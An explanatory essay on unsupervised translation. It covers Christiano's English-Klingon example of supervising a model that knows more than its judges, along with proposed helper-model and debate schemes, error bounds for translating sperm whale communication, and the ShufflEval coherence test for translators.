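These methods can still work because real languages are much less symmetrical than the aspirin texts. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) cites successes with English and French and with the programming languages Python and Java. If two sets of texts have complex, asymmetrical patterns and cover similar subjects, there may be hardly more than one simple way to fit them together.

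### Fluent in English and Klingon

In 2020 Paul Christiano used unsupervised translation to illustrate a problem in supervising AI. In his example, a language model trains on plenty of English and Klingon, the alien language from *Star Trek*, but sees no translations, and nobody speaks both languages. The model becomes fluent in each, so it presumably has much of the knowledge it needs to translate. Christiano asked how anyone could train it to translate as well as it can.

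He didn't expect every phrase to have an English equivalent. It would be enough for the model to explain that a word means a small animal, perhaps like a frog, that is familiar to most Klingon speakers, and to note that the meaning is uncertain. As far as he knew, existing unsupervised methods couldn't produce such explanations, and he saw no reason to think they extracted everything the model had learned.

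Human feedback is the usual way to train a model towards what people want. People compare two outputs, and training makes the model produce more of the kind they prefer. But a judge who knows no Klingon can only compare the English, so they may prefer a confident mistake to a correct but awkward explanation.

Debate is a proposed way to help a judge who doesn't know both languages, in which two models argue for different answers. Suppose one says that the Klingon word "qapla" means "great success" and the other says it means "minor success". They can quote passages that contain the word, but each passage is weak evidence. To interpret a passage, they first have to agree on what its other words mean, which leads to many more disputes that are no simpler than the original one.

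For example, suppose each passage independently multiplies the odds in favour of "great success" by 1.05. Ten passages multiply the odds by only about 1.6, but 200 multiply them by about 17,000. A model trained on all 200 could have excellent grounds for its answer and still be unable to convince a judge who has time to read only ten. The model may not even be able to list the passages. As Christiano pointed out, Spanish speakers don't remember every text from which they learned a word.

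### The helper model

Christiano's tentative solution is to train a second model, the helper, to explain Klingon to people:

1. Researchers take passages from the Klingon texts and hide the next word.
2. A person predicts that word, using the helper's explanations of the passage.
3. Training adjusts the helper so that the person's predictions improve.
4. The person then uses the same helper to judge English translations of Klingon.
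5. These judgements serve as the reward for training a translator.

Anyone can check the predictions, because the next word is in the text. If a helper explains "qapla" as "failure", a person may wrongly expect the next sentence to contain an apology.

A reader objected that a useless explanation can also lead to the right prediction. If the passage is a list of fruit and the next word is the Klingon for "pineapple", the helper can improve the prediction without explaining the passage, either by supplying that word or by claiming that the passage is about a spiky fruit that people put on pizza.

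Checking by prediction could also miss consistent mistakes. In the aspirin texts, a helper that swaps "take" and "avoid" supports the same predictions as a correct one, because "dus" always comes next. Longer texts should expose more of these mistakes, but another reader wondered whether they would expose enough.

Christiano had similar doubts. Among helpers that lead to good predictions, training has to favour those that explain meanings, because otherwise the helper could just be another copy of the Klingon model. Favouring them requires a prior, a judgement of how plausible each possible helper is before any data come in. He had no credible way to write one for programs this complicated, and called the idea a "vague hope". In the discussion below his post, he was slightly more optimistic about translation, where a crude preference for helpers that mostly explain terms might be enough.

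Readers suggested having each debater write a whole Klingon dictionary and having a judge test both on a random passage. Christiano answered that this would take too many resources to repeat throughout training, and that someone with only a Spanish dictionary is a mediocre translator of Spanish. Readers also suggested having the model continue an English report that begins by saying that researchers have worked out what a Klingon phrase means. At best, this predicts what human researchers would conclude, which may be less than the model could provide.

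Christiano expected the same difficulty wherever models learn things that no person knows. If a model recommends a business plan because of patterns in its training data, its users may be unable to check the reasoning. They may fall behind competitors if they ignore the advice, but if they follow it, they can judge the model only by results that are easy to measure.

### Whales and plausible English

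Goldwasser and colleagues, who belong to a sperm whale research project called CETI, study whether the texts can determine the right translation at all. To define "right", they imagine a mermaid who is fluent in English and in the language of the whales. If a whale says something for which English has no words, she may write "(something about echolocation)". The error of a translator is the probability that its output differs from hers:

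$$\text{err}(\theta) = \Pr_{x \sim \mu}\left[f_\theta(x) \neq f_\star(x)\right]$$

Here x is a text drawn from the source language μ, f_θ is the translator under test, and f_⋆ is the mermaid. The definition is strict, since "medication" counts as an error if the mermaid wrote "medicine". A bound on this error therefore also bounds any more lenient measure on a scale from 0 to 1. But the definition assumes a correct translation without explaining what makes it correct, so it doesn't answer Quine.

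Nobody can consult the mermaid, so the method uses a prior ρ over English texts, which says how plausible each one is as a translation from whale. Ordinary English is a poor guide because whales don't talk about smartphones. A language model with a description of whale life in its prompt might do better. Given m source texts, the method picks the translator whose outputs are most plausible overall:

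$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log\frac{1}{\rho(f_\theta(x_i))}$$

This is the calculation that exposed the swapped dictionary when the English texts mostly said "take".

A language model can also help detect sentences that don't fit together. Goldwasser and colleagues used GPT-3 to compare the probabilities of two versions of a short exchange. In one, a speaker returns from "the reef", where there were many sea turtles. In the other, the speaker returns from "the ocean basin", but the turtles are still at the reef. The opening parts were about equally probable, but with the turtles included, the consistent version was about 10,000 times as probable. Changing "reef" to "basin" throughout didn't fix the problem, presumably because GPT-3's training data suggest that turtles don't live so deep.

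### Why a complex language is easier to check

The proofs use two simplified models of language. One assumes that the laws of nature make certain texts implausible in both languages, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". A wrong translator will sometimes turn a sensible source text into this kind of nonsense, which reveals that the translator is wrong.

Suppose the aspirin language gains more nouns, and one in ten of its possible sentences, chosen at random, is nonsense in both languages, as "Patients take smoke" might be. The swap can be detected if, for at least one noun, exactly one of the two sentences with "take" and "avoid" is nonsense. With one noun, the chance of this is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. It rises to 86% with ten nouns and 98% with twenty. The calculation assumes that every sensible sentence occurs in the texts and that the system translates each word the same way everywhere.

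A similar argument gives the general bound. Suppose a translator is wrong about a share ε of texts, and each wrong translation has a probability α of being nonsense. It then gets through m texts undetected with a probability of about e^(−εαm). If there are |Θ| possible translators, some bad ones will probably get through by luck unless εαm is larger than about ln |Θ|. Up to a constant factor, the error of the chosen translator is therefore at most

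$$\text{err}(\hat{\theta}) = O\left(\frac{\ln|\Theta|}{\alpha\,\min(m, |T|)}\right)$$

Here |T| is the number of different texts in the source language. It appears in the bound because repeating the same texts eventually stops exposing new mistakes. A more complex language has a larger |T|, which lowers the bound if the translator doesn't become much more complicated.

Suppose α is 0.1 and the translator takes 1,000 bits to describe, which is enough to pair about 170 words with 170 others. The full theorem, with its constants, then guarantees an error below 5% with 99% probability, given about 840,000 source texts from a language with at least 13.4 million texts. Modern translation systems have billions of parameters, for which the bound would require an impractical amount of data. Large networks usually learn from far less data than such bounds suggest, so the formula is more useful for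 showing which factors matter than for deciding how much whale sound to record.

The other model represents a language as a network of facts, such as which animal eats which. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate it with three Welsh sentences, "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog". The English texts say that sharks eat sharks, sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring and herring eat tiny crustaceans. Only one English sentence names the same animal twice, so "siarc" is probably "shark". "Eog" appears with it elsewhere and should be "salmon", which leaves "herring" for "bennog". The bound for this model is

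$$\text{err}(\hat{\theta}) \le C\left(\frac{\log n}{d\,\alpha^2} + \sqrt{\frac{r\,\log n}{m\,\alpha^2}}\right)$$

Here C is a constant, n is the number of animals in the English network, r is the number in the Welsh one, α measures how closely the two networks match, and d is the average number of connections per animal. The second term shrinks as researchers collect more texts, but the first doesn't. If the networks have few connections or match poorly, some animals may remain indistinguishable no matter how many texts researchers collect.

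Both results depend on several assumptions:

- The correct translator is among the candidates.
- Different source texts have different translations. An appendix relaxes this.
- The prior never gives a correct translation zero probability.
- Computing time doesn't matter. Finding the best translator could take far longer than anyone can wait.

The experiments that support the theorems used artificial data, including a network of only ten animals. For real whales, the prior may be the weakest part of the method. Whales might say things about echolocation that are ordinary to them but that a model trained on human writing would rate as very unlikely. The method would then select a wrong translation that sounds more normal, as it did with the texts from the allergy ward.

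### Shuffling the translation

Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025), three members of the same project, propose a simpler test in *On Non-Interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*. They start with the danger that a system invents fluent English. They print three English versions of one article in Santali, a language of India. One is about a rosary, one about a railway line in Patna, and one about children and wild animals. All three sound plausible, but the article is about the railway.

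Their test, ShufflEval, works as follows:

1. Researchers divide the source into segments, such as paragraphs or the turns of a conversation.
2. The system translates each segment without seeing the others.
3. A program shuffles the translated segments.
4. A language model compares the original order with the shuffled one and picks the more coherent.
5. The program repeats this with other shuffles. The score is the share of comparisons that the original order wins.

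The segments must be translated separately, because a system that sees the whole article can invent one consistent story. If it invents each paragraph on its own, the original order should beat a shuffled one only half the time.

Six paragraphs can be put in 719 wrong orders, so Paradise and colleagues tried ten at random. They showed GPT-5 the correct order alongside each shuffled one twice, reversing their positions the second time, because some models tend to pick whatever comes first. On original English articles, GPT-5 picked the correct order 96% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-3.5.

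They tested 15 language models as translators of 100 Wikipedia articles in ten languages with little data, and of texts in ten languages that GPT-5 had invented. For comparison, GPT-4 scored the same translations against English references. The correlations between the two scores were:

| Averages compared | Wikipedia | Invented languages |
|---|---|---|
| Translation systems | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Source languages | 0.86 | 0.94 |

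For individual Wikipedia articles, the correlation was only 0.54. Averaging removes much of the noise, some of which came from English articles that weren't really translations of the source. The systems also ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, and large differences in quality are easier to rank than small ones. For the invented languages, each system's prompt included a full description of the language, which nobody could supply for whale communication.

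A perfect translator can fail the shuffle test if the order of the source doesn't matter. Paradise and colleagues imagine cows that keep repeating "I'm here. Where are you?" If every segment began with a higher number than the last, a bad translator could get a perfect score by translating only the numbers, though anyone who read the output would notice.

A word that is mistranslated the same way every time is harder to notice. In another imagined conversation, a young whale asks to dive, and an older one replies that they surfaced only ten breaths ago. The young whale insists that it was fifty, and the older one asks for ten more. If the system wrote "minutes" instead of "breaths" every time, the original order would still make the most sense. The test can show that the English reflects something in the source, but not that each word is right.

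### Watching and taking part

Quine's linguist could say "Gavagai?" and see how people responded, whereas the shuffle test uses only recorded texts. With animals, asking questions usually means playing sounds to them, which can harm them. Paradise and colleagues cite sperm whales that interrupted feeding or resting dives when they heard recordings of killer whales.

The paper therefore compares learning from experiments with learning from observation alone. If an observation costs 1/2,400 as much as an experiment, observation alone comes within about 0.05 of the result from experiments, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a quarter of the budget. In the model, each experiment supplies a full bit of information about the best translator, an assumption that favors experiments.

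But the result concerns a translator's score on a chosen measure, such as plausibility or the shuffle test. If the swapped dictionary scores as well as the correct one, more recordings or experiments won't distinguish them until the measure changes. An experimenter could change it by offering Karl an aspirin after he says "rin". Paradise and colleagues accept that interaction may be particularly valuable for fine distinctions and situations that recordings don't cover.

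A record of the situation can partly replace a bilingual judge. In the driving game, the game recorded where each car was, so Andreas and colleagues could check translations by their effects on beliefs and actions. They also replayed a person's moves and translated messages to a network to see how well the two would cooperate. Whale researchers could similarly use location, temperature or feeding patterns, though these reveal much less about what the whales might be discussing.

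Recent work on human languages also tests translation in conversation. In *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, Haznitrama and Oh (2026) simulate users who reply to translated messages. Automatic judges score each turn and the whole conversation, and the researchers checked these judges against human annotations. In *Ouvia* (2026), two people act out a spoken exchange through a translation system. The speaker's message contains details such as names and quantities, and a third person who knows both languages checks whether those details came through correctly.

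A bilingual checker matters because a conversation can go smoothly even when the translation is wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues describe two beings who talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural. Quine counted smooth conversation as a sign of a good translation manual, along with accurate predictions of how people react. If the choice is between translating a word as "rabbit" or as "rabbit parts", there may be nothing more to find out. But if a translator confuses "take" with "avoid", someone could swallow the wrong pill after a conversation that seemed to go well.

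### What is left of the Klingon problem

Research since 2020 has made part of Christiano's question more precise. Goldwasser and colleagues give conditions under which the correct translation is nearly the only plausible one. The shuffle test gives a score that people can calculate without knowing the source language. Someone could train a translator on that score, though this would risk over-optimisation.

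Neither result shows how to get a model to use everything it has learned. A model might have learned that "qapla" means "great success" and still translate it as "success", which would fit just as well in almost any text. The shuffle test also gives one score for a whole translation, and it can't produce the explanation Christiano wanted, which would compare an unfamiliar animal to a frog and give the model's level of uncertainty.

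Even for human languages, finding this kind of gap has required people who know both. Huang and colleagues relied on professional translators to find the phrases that GPT-3.5-turbo could explain but not translate. Researchers could test Christiano's helper similarly, by training it on a human language without bilingual people and having them check its translations only at the end. A good result would be encouraging for Klingon, but it would depend partly on how much human languages have in common.
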